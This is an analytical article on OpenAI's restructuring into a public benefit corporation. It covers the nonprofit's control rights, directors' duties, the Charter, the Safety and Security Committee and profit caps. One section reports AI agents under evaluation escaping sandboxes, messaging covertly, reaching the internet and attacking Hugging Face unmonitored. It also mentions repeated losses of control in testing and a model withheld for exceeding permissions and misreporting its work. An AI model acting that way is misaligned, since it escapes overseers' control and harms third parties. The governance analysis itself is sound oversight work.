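If the company's directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the nonprofit could still replace them with directors who would. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so some of them would have to vote themselves off it. Mowshowitz would have preferred the nonprofit to be able to hire and fire the chief executive directly, because the extra step matters a lot when events move fast. Even so, he was "reasonably happy" with the control rights as a whole and thought they were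 about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC.

#### Pressure from other stockholders

The other stockholders' power to remove directors looks modest, since at closing they needed 90% of the shares not held by the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain still raised the concern that investors could use it against directors they considered too devoted to the mission. They can remove at most one-third of the board a year, which lets the nonprofit replace anyone they remove and keep its majority. Without that limit, they could in theory have dismissed every appointee they disliked and so cancelled out the nonprofit's choices. The remaining danger is that directors who know investors can remove them may be more careful not to upset those investors.

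#### Giving up the Class N shares

The nonprofit's rights last only while it holds the Class N stock. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum leaves the decision to give up the stock, "if ever", to the nonprofit's own board. If it gave up the stock, the nonprofit would lose its power to appoint directors and all six approvals at once. Jill Horwitz, a law professor, asked when speaking to Engadget in May 2025 whether the nonprofit would appoint the company's board forever. The agreed terms let it do so for as long as it chooses to keep the stock.

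Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the nonprofit to give up the shares. The directors owe their duties to the charity's mission, so they would have to justify the decision as serving it, and the nonprofit would have to notify California's attorney general before consenting to a change of control. Those are real obstacles, but no outside body has to agree in advance, so a board that had convinced itself the mission required a more conventional company might overcome them.

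The nonprofit could keep its Class N shares and still fail to protect the mission. Not For Private Gain considered what would happen if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company. The power to hire and fire directors would then protect those same people from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the public. OpenAI may have seen early on that special voting rights could protect a board in this way. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the company was considering them for the nonprofit, possibly to guard against a hostile takeover bid from Musk. The same legal terms that keep out a hostile buyer also keep a complacent board in place.

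To use its rights well, the nonprofit also needs some capacity to monitor the company. As of September 2026, it had not appointed its own chief executive. It had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group.

Going public would put the most pressure on the nonprofit's control. The memorandum does not end the Class N rights when OpenAI Group goes public, so the nonprofit would keep them by default. But new investors might be reluctant to buy shares in a company whose board they cannot elect, and OpenAI might then ask the nonprofit to accept weaker rights. Items 5 and 6 would let the nonprofit refuse. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that the nonprofit would keep its power to appoint and remove directors after the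 company went public.

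## When the mission comes before profit

The nonprofit appoints every director of OpenAI Group, but that does not determine what they must do when the mission and profit conflict. Taylor and Altman promised in May 2025 that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit. Critics replied that the mission could still have lower priority in a PBC than in a charity.

### The duty to balance

Section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to be "managed in a manner that balances" its public benefit, the interests of the people it affects and its stockholders' "pecuniary interests". Section 365 gives the directors the same duty. Neither section ranks or weights the three interests. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

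Whitmer explained to Wiblin in May 2025 why this worried the critics. His argument has three steps:

1. A PBC's directors do not owe the beneficiaries of its mission the special duty that a charity's directors owe theirs, even if the two missions are identical.
2. Directors chosen by the nonprofit, and any replacements, take on the PBC's duty when they act for the company. They might want to put the mission first and not be free to do so.
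3. The power to appoint directors therefore cannot secure the mission's priority. OpenAI has to write that priority into the certificate.

The second step is the most debatable. Wiblin's introduction to the interview claimed that, by default, PBC directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". That is probably too strong. Delaware courts defer to boards a good deal, as Whitmer himself noted, and section 365 seems to protect directors who turn down revenue for a carefully considered public reason. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter of Harvard (2026) concluded that any duties OpenAI's directors owe to investors do not stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit, though they were writing after OpenAI had agreed its special terms.

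Not For Private Gain made a more careful claim in its May letter, that by default the law would not require a PBC's directors to put the mission first. If the law only allows them to, whether they do depends on who they are and how much pressure they face.

Whitmer, who said he was not a corporate lawyer, was not sure how far a certificate could change this. It cannot contradict the statute, and the statute makes balancing part of what a PBC is. He suggested keeping the balance but putting "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially in critical decisions such as releasing a very advanced model. He warned that there was little case law and that stockholders could challenge whatever OpenAI wrote.

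### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI's lawyers addressed the directors' duty in their 15 May letter to Bonta, which responded to the California coalition's April petition. The coalition had asked him to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. The lawyers rejected all three requests. They also accused the petitioners of misconceptions, including the belief that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. Obsolete, which obtained the letter, pointed out that this had been OpenAI's publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote its petition. Its reporter also found Musk's name nearly twenty times in the 13-page letter, although Musk was not a petitioner.

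The lawyers agreed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the three interests, and they presented this as an advantage. They said it would provide "accountability to investors and other stakeholders and a recognizable capital structure", while the nonprofit's board would keep the company faithful to the mission under its "controlling eye".

OpenAI was therefore answering an objection about the directors' duties by pointing to the nonprofit's control. This does not answer Whitmer, who had already assumed that the nonprofit would choose the directors and asked what the law would then require of them. The lawyers' own wording reflects this difference, since they wrote that Microsoft had invested in the LLC "with profit always subordinated to the social mission" but made no such claim for the PBC.

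The lawyers also argued that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. This is a serious concern, since a company that cannot afford computing power will have little influence over AGI. But it is mainly an argument for issuing ordinary shares. The lawyers attributed investors' reluctance to the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and OpenAI could have offered those while still asking for the strongest duty to the mission that Delaware law allows. They also warned about competition from Musk's xAI, which they described as a PBC without a charitable mission, so by their own account a company's legal form reveals little about its priorities.

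The lawyers cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, as a precedent. Mozilla supports their legal point that a charity may pursue its mission through a business. It is less helpful on whether the mission comes before profit because, as Fried and Reiter note, Mozilla has no investors who bought shares to make money. Its directors therefore do not face the conflict that worried OpenAI's critics.

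### The October 2025 clause

The attorneys general obtained a different rule for safety and security decisions. Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum says OpenAI Group's certificate must require its board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware set the same condition. The clause is in Article III of the certificate, a copy of which accompanies Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

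Suppose extra safety testing would delay a model by three months and cost OpenAI Group $1 billion in sales. The directors would weigh the stockholders' loss against the benefits of testing under the default rule, but the clause requires them to disregard that loss. On this point, the new wording is stricter than the best-known clause of the LLC's operating agreement, which put the mission above profit but did not forbid considering profit.

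The directors can still take money into account by arguing that OpenAI needs the $1 billion to stay ahead of its competitors and that the mission depends on its staying ahead. The OpenAI Charter gives this argument some support, because one of its principles is that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument for the restructuring. A director could sincerely believe that the mission requires the money, and outsiders would struggle to tell that belief from concern about the share price.

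On all other matters, the directors balance the mission with other interests. This gives the mission much less priority than it had under the LLC, where it came first across the whole business, and less than Not For Private Gain had requested in May. Even so, the group called the clause the most important concession the states had obtained. In its November 2025 statement, it regretted that the clause did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

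Jennings's Delaware Department of Justice described the result more broadly, announcing that OpenAI's commitments would ensure the "ongoing primacy of the nonprofit's public safety mission throughout the OpenAI enterprise". That is a reasonable description for safety and security. But OpenAI's mission also concerns who benefits from AGI, and on that subject the directors can weigh the public's interest against the stockholders'. OpenAI describes its PBC structure as "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together", which gives no guidance on which should come first when they conflict.

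The clause may also face a legal challenge. The attorneys general tied it to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages the company except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. An investor could argue that the certificate cannot remove stockholders' interests from a balance that the PBC statute requires. Whitmer had raised this risk in May for any such clause. But OpenAI's investors would struggle to claim they were surprised, because the certificate is public.

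#### Whether directors might do too much

Most critics feared that directors would do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter agree that they might, but think directors with the power to override investors might also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that a board of independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. During the long battle that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, so the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

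Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and it ended with Altman back in charge and all but one of the original directors gone. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. They add that when a company gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, less cautious rivals may take it.

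Two cases are not much evidence, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. The authors also say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society overall. Still, their argument shows a limit of the clause, which removes a motive for bad safety decisions but cannot give directors good judgment. If directors are too cautious, OpenAI can release a model later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous release.

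### Who decides what counts as a safety issue

Directors follow one rule on safety and another on everything else, so how they classify a decision determines which rule applies. The California memorandum does not fully define "safety and security issues", specifying only that they include every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee, the nonprofit board committee that reviews model development and release. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase. The group suggested that OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing its contract with the nonprofit on the committee's powers.

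In practice, the company's directors are the first to judge any matter that comes before them. The committee can also bring a matter under the mission-only rule by acting on it, if the matter is within its authority.

Releasing a dangerous model is clearly a safety issue. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so the directors cannot treat the decision as ordinary business just because the model has passed its tests. The clause does not cover the price of a ChatGPT subscription. The price affects the mission because it helps determine who can use the technology, but the directors may weigh wider access against revenue.

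OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is harder to classify. It is a sale to a customer, which suggests that the directors may weigh profit against the mission. But it also concerns where and how people use OpenAI's models, and the committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". If the committee reviewed the contract, it had to consider only the mission, whereas the company's board could have weighed the revenue against the risks if it treated the contract as purely commercial.

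The clause applies to directors, but employees make many of the decisions that affect safety. On 27 June 2026, a week before the server crash that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations. They advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only requirement, partly because of this episode.

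The rating is a reasonable warning but does not prove a breach. The public does not know what OpenAI's directors were told or what they considered, and a bad safety decision does not show that they weighed stockholders' interests. The attorneys general would need records of the directors' reasons as well as their decisions to judge compliance.

### The OpenAI Charter

A duty to consider only the mission is hard to apply if the mission is a single sentence about benefiting humanity. The OpenAI Charter explains the mission further, with principles on broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation.

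The promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it comes under long-term safety. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. The promise covered only a rival that was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

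The LLC's operating agreement gave the Charter legal force, but the October 2025 terms are weaker. Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Jennings's office summarised its own condition slightly more strongly, as the PBC "using the principles" in the Charter. One of the office's lawyers told the *Financial Times* that this was "one of the key concessions that we got".

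OpenAI can meet a duty to publish the Charter by leaving it on its website. If the promise to stop and assist were in the certificate of incorporation, it would bind OpenAI Group's directors, and the company could remove it only by amending the certificate. If the promise were in Article III, which states the mission, that amendment would also need the nonprofit's written approval.

The Charter is not on the list of six matters that need the nonprofit's approval, and the California memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before editing it. The memorandum requires notice of some changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that means the certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers often call a charter. It is unclear whether OpenAI must keep publishing the October 2025 text of the Charter or may post a revised version at the same web address.

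Another reason Whitmer had given for using the certificate was that anyone buying shares would know OpenAI might one day stop competing, and could not complain later that nobody had warned them. A statement on a website gives investors some notice, but they could more easily argue that they never agreed to it.

Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that the promise would not legally bind the PBC unless OpenAI put it in the certificate. The group still thought the concession was important, because OpenAI had recommitted to the Charter and the attorneys general could judge its conduct by the Charter's principles. It also hoped the Charter would keep OpenAI from treating its mission as simply building AGI, which is how the company has sometimes described it. The mission is to ensure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, which could require OpenAI to stand aside.

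The mission-only clause might make the promise easier to keep. The promise is meant to prevent a dangerous race, so a decision to stop competing would probably count as a safety issue, and the directors could then make it without considering the stockholders' losses. But they would still have to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared the right values. The Charter leaves so much to judgment that the promise would be hard to enforce even if it were in the certificate.

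In September 2026 the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but the company had given little indication of how it regarded the promise. Altman had recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right about the pace of progress, rivals might also be within two years of AGI, the period in the Charter's example. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on the mission and to explain how it was preparing to carry it out.

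### The word "safely"

After comparing OpenAI's tax forms, Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reported in The Conversation in February 2026 that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement. On the forms for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, the mission is only "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

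The form's new wording of the mission had been in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation since April 2020 at the latest, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the certificate's purpose seven months before Altman signed the form. For several years, the mission summary OpenAI gave the tax authorities had differed from the mission that legally bound its directors. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the summary six times in nine filings. The tax form only describes the mission, so removing a word from it did not change the directors' legal duties.

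Ebrahim saw the deletions as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profit above the safety of its products. He acknowledged the mission-only clause but thought it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentioned it. He also criticised the attorneys general for letting this happen, and noted that the California memorandum did not show whether Bonta knew about the deletion. That may be because Altman signed the form three weeks after the memorandum.

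According to Fortune, OpenAI had addressed the change when it announced the restructuring. OpenAI holds that the mission "requires simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world", a statement Ebrahim quoted from its website. On this view, AGI cannot benefit humanity unless it is safe, so the mission does not need the extra word. Jennings's office took a similar view in October, when it described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology".

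The certificate's wording counters the claim that OpenAI removed safety from its legal mission in 2025, but Ebrahim's point about accountability still has some merit. The mission-only clause refers directors to a goal that does not state how much risk is acceptable. A director could believe in good faith that releasing a powerful model sooner would benefit humanity, and the mission's wording alone would not show that the director was wrong. The Charter offers more guidance, but OpenAI Group is only required to publish it, not to include it in its certificate.

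The other phrase that OpenAI deleted, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", is closer to what changed in October 2025. The nonprofit's directors must still always put its mission first, but the directors of the company it controls now have to consider stockholders' returns when safety and security are not at issue.

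## The Safety and Security Committee

Altman wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI's commitment to safety was growing stronger, but he did not say who could stop an unsafe release. The October 2025 terms give that power to the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the nonprofit's directors.

### How the committee got its powers

The committee began as an advisory body. In August 2024, it made recommendations on safety and security decisions, and its members included Altman, Taylor, other directors and some of the company's technical experts (OpenAI, 2024). The following month, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and without Altman or Taylor. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before each major release. Together with the full board,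 it could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The nonprofit's board had set out these powers in a unanimous written consent (a resolution that directors sign instead of voting at a meeting) dated 15 September 2024. The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes one line, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, in model development and deployment. OpenAI had not published the full consent by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to.

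In 2024 the nonprofit managed the LLC, so it could enforce its committee's decisions without a contract. OpenAI Group has its own board, so without new terms the committee could have reviewed the company's work but not given it orders. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum therefore keeps the committee in the nonprofit and requires the nonprofit and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with OpenAI's existing practice. California's attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, but the public has not seen the contract.

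Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the "applicable risk thresholds". OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. An internal group judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough. Without paragraph 11, managers could argue that the committee had no right to block a model that had passed this process. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same condition.

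The limits of these powers are less clear. In his November 2025 interview with Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin guessed that the committee could probably also stop OpenAI from training a dangerous model. The memorandum partly supports this, since the committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the only power to halt that it explicitly gives the committee is over releases. Whitmer thought there was at least an argument that the committee decides for itself what falls within its remit.

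The nonprofit's board might also be able to narrow the committee's authority. The memorandum requires the nonprofit to give California advance notice of any material change, but not to get its consent. Most of the directors who would vote on such a change also sit on the company's board. California could still argue that a change broke the agreement, because the same paragraph promises that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases.

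### One release under three structures

Suppose OpenAI expects a new model to earn $2 billion in its first year. The model is within the company's risk thresholds, but the nonprofit's directors believe criminals could use it to attack hospital computers, and they want to hold it back.

Under the old LLC, a majority of the nonprofit's directors could have voted to stop the release, and the company would have had to comply. The directors would have been allowed to consider the $2 billion only as a means to the mission. If the chief executive had refused, the board could have dismissed him, though Altman's quick return in 2023 showed how hard that was in practice.

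If OpenAI had turned the LLC into a PBC with no special terms, the nonprofit would have been an ordinary stockholder with perhaps 26% of the votes. It could have asked, but not ordered, the company's directors to stop the release. The directors would have had to balance the $2 billion against the danger to hospitals, and the law would probably have allowed either decision. If they had chosen to release the model, the nonprofit could not have replaced them alone. Even with other stockholders' help, it would probably have replaced them too late to stop the release.

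Under the October terms, OpenAI Group needs the committee's approval to release the model. The committee's members may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' interest in the $2 billion. They can refuse without persuading the company's board or replacing any of its directors. If the company released the model anyway, it would presumably break its contract with the nonprofit, which could sue or use its Class N shares to install new directors.

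For this model, the October terms give the nonprofit nearly the same power it had through the LLC. But the directors might think the model is safe and still object to it because, for example, it would put millions of people out of work and enrich only a few. The LLC's manager could have stopped the release for that reason too, but the committee probably could not unless it showed that mass unemployment was a safety issue. If the committee could not stop the release, the company's board could weigh the harm against the revenue.

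The October terms also leave the decision to fewer people. If most of the committee wanted to approve the dangerous model, the nonprofit's other directors would have no obvious way to veto the release themselves. They would have to change the committee's membership or replace the company's directors, and might not have time for either.

### Members and information

The committee had four members in October 2025, all of them part-time:

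- **Zico Kolter**, the chair, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 his research team developed automated ways to get past the safeguards of language models.
- **Adam D'Angelo** is co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.
- **Paul Nakasone** is a retired US Army general who led the military's Cyber Command.
- **Nicole Seligman** is a former general counsel of Sony.

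Wiblin thought their skills complemented one another. He noted that none had publicly taken a strong position on how dangerous AI is, which made them seem open to persuasion. The committee appears to have had five members since Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026 (Christiano, 2026). Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who considers the near-term risk of losing control of AI serious.

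Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of OpenAI Group. The chair therefore doesn't have to serve stockholders as well as the mission, but could miss discussions of a release among the company's directors. To prevent this, the paragraph lets Kolter, the chair, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives all the information the board regularly gets, and anything else it gets about AI safety and security. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so they already have access as directors.

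Kolter's right to information depends on what reaches the company's board. If employees notice a problem and managers do not report it to the directors, paragraph 10 does not entitle him to hear about it. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would also receive regular reports on current and future models and meet representatives of the safety teams, but those reports come from the company the committee is supposed to oversee.

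### Staff

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that around 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Those people work for the company, and the committee has no known staff of its own.

The committee may be able to borrow some of OpenAI Group's employees. Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, AI models and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Whitmer suggested the committee could use this to summon employees to help it oversee the company, and to demand access to models and computing power. Borrowed employees would bring expertise, but they might hesitate to criticise the managers who decide their pay and promotion.

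Paragraph 13 of the memorandum lets the nonprofit get help if it asks, but it does not mention the committee or set a minimum number of staff. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, therefore goes too far in claiming that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the nonprofit has asked for help, because OpenAI has not published the agreement that carries out paragraph 13. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on resources, largely because it could see little support for oversight.

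Taylor's testimony at the same trial added to the group's worries. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of an organisation whose committee can halt the company's releases, but the question was about research, so his answer does not prove that he overlooks the committee's work.

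The committee relies on risk assessments by OpenAI's safety staff, and without its own staff it would find it hard to tell whether their quality had fallen. The *Financial Times* reported that in late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Spreading the work among specialists need not make the assessments worse.

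### Whether the committee will use its powers

Whitmer worried most that four volunteer directors with other jobs would oversee a huge, fast-growing business. "It's too much to ask of anybody," he said, and he thought it would be "a big failure mode" if they had to work without staff. Wiblin added that the members would need a lot of courage to block a product when investors such as Microsoft had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. He did not think hiring dozens of advisers for the committee would be excessive.

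More staff would help the committee discover that a model was dangerous, but its members would still have to decide to stop the release, and they could face pressure from the company, its investors and its employees. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, especially if the committee could hire people. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously.

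A listener to Wiblin's podcast was more hopeful. In a comment that Wiblin read out, the listener argued that the nonprofit's wider control over the LLC had been "illusory in practice", because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The listener thought people might take the nonprofit's new powers more seriously, even though they were weaker on paper, because it and OpenAI had agreed on them deliberately and the attorneys general were watching. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction". He agreed that the states were now paying attention, but thought the public had still lost a great deal compared with what OpenAI was meant to be.

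The argument is plausible, but most of the committee's explicit powers were not new. Kolter told O'Brien that the October agreements largely confirmed its existing authority. The main change was that two attorneys general had written the powers into their conditions and could complain if OpenAI ignored them. If the listener was right, the committee should have become more active after October 2025.

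### Delays the committee requested

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath, and testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

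The two delays are the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. But Not For Private Gain noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. Both delays may have come before the October 2025 terms, so they do not show whether the committee became more active afterwards. Because Kolter said "requested," it is also unclear whether the committee has ever had to order anything. The company may have cooperated because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for anything the company would find very hard to accept.

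Outsiders cannot tell from late releases how often the committee has intervened, because OpenAI also delays models for other reasons. In June 2026, for example, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder case for the committee. The models responsible were still in testing, so the power to halt a release could not have helped much. The committee would have had to use its broader authority over development, which it could do only if it knew what was happening.

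OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. It relied on sandboxes, isolated computer environments, to contain the models. The timeline below combines Not For Private Gain's account with Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, a report on OpenAI's investigation of itself.

| Date in 2026 | What the AI agents did | How OpenAI responded |
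|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began exchanging messages on an improvised message board | A team noticed that month but did not understand the significance |
| By 26 May | Reached the open internet | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Continued their suspicious activity | Responders traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping was not required |
| 4 July | Crashed an internal server | Staff patched it, wiping the message board, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
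| Mid-July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident |

According to the public record, OpenAI's employees made the decisions before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether the committee had any part in the decision to resume testing. If nobody told the committee, the company needs a firmer duty to report incidents. Better reporting would not have fixed the problem if the committee knew and let the tests go on, and its members' judgment would then be in question.

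The committee could have asked about OpenAI's monitoring even without hearing of a particular escape. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it admitted that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Monitoring dangerous internal tests seems to be the kind of safety practice that the 2024 consent tells the committee to review. It is not publicly known whether the members ever raised the subject.

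The committee would also have needed help deciding which incidents mattered. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which names the nonprofit as a defendant, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Part-time directors could not investigate every case themselves, which makes the apparent lack of staff more serious.

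The committee's role after the attack is a little clearer. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). In its report of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The committee therefore oversaw the review of an attack that its own oversight might have prevented. By early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA (2026) carried in Ukrainian.

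In August, OpenAI also paused many of the training and testing jobs for its upcoming Astra models until they met stricter security requirements. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These measures address some of the weaknesses the attack exposed. OpenAI presented them as the company's work, and the public does not know whether the committee asked for any of them.

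### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, weeks after the attack. It had determined that the model's cyber capability was critical, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for that level to the framework before any model reached it but, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, had not done so by the start of September. The company's written rules therefore offered little guidance, and the committee's judgment mattered more than usual.

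TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. If so, the committee must have allowed Astra's release, but it may have required further testing or safeguards first. OpenAI does not appear to have published the committee's decision or reasons.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks and permissions users gave it and for telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", since a model more careful about its limits may give up more easily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presented this as the company's decision. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted that the announcement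 came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference.

This decision is evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model over safety concerns, but not yet that the committee made it do so. Managers may have acted on their own, perhaps expecting the committee to object, or they may have reconsidered because the committee asked for more information. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model, since customers would not want an AI agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. It had released two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it had less to lose by waiting.

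Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI earlier that month to disclose when and how the committee used its authority. Kolter's concern for confidentiality justifies keeping some details private, especially those that would help attackers. But OpenAI could say whether the committee had approved a model, required changes or halted its release without revealing how to misuse the model.

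## Profit caps and the nonprofit's stake

The Safety and Security Committee can hold back a dangerous model, but it doesn't decide who receives OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's mission also applies to how profits are shared, because AGI would hardly benefit all of humanity if a few investors kept most of the proceeds. From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI addressed this by capping what investors could earn and leaving any profit above the caps to the nonprofit.

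### How the caps worked

OpenAI agreed on a maximum return with each investor in advance. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. TechCrunch wrote in 2019 that the cap on a $10 million investment, for example, would apply only after the investment had returned $1 billion.

OpenAI's profits went first to the equity holders, up to their caps, and then to the nonprofit, with a special rule for AGI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* description quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Mask Comes Off* (2024). In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that once the company had paid investors and employees what it owed them, it would become a nonprofit again.

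OpenAI expected the nonprofit to receive the most, even though it would be paid last. In 2019 it wrote that if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. In the meantime the nonprofit had little money. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

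The caps were also meant to avoid what Obsolete called "the corrupting influence of profit-maximization". An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit and so has less reason to push the company for it. This works only if the cap is low enough to reach. At the trial of his lawsuit, Musk was asked about his earlier testimony that OpenAI had kept its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. "It depends on how high the cap is," he replied, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). With a "super high" cap, he said, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

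### How high the later caps were

The cap of 100 times the investment applied to very little of the money OpenAI raised. The first round, which had that cap, raised just over $100 million, so its investors could together receive little more than $10 billion. Later investors put in far more and negotiated their own caps.

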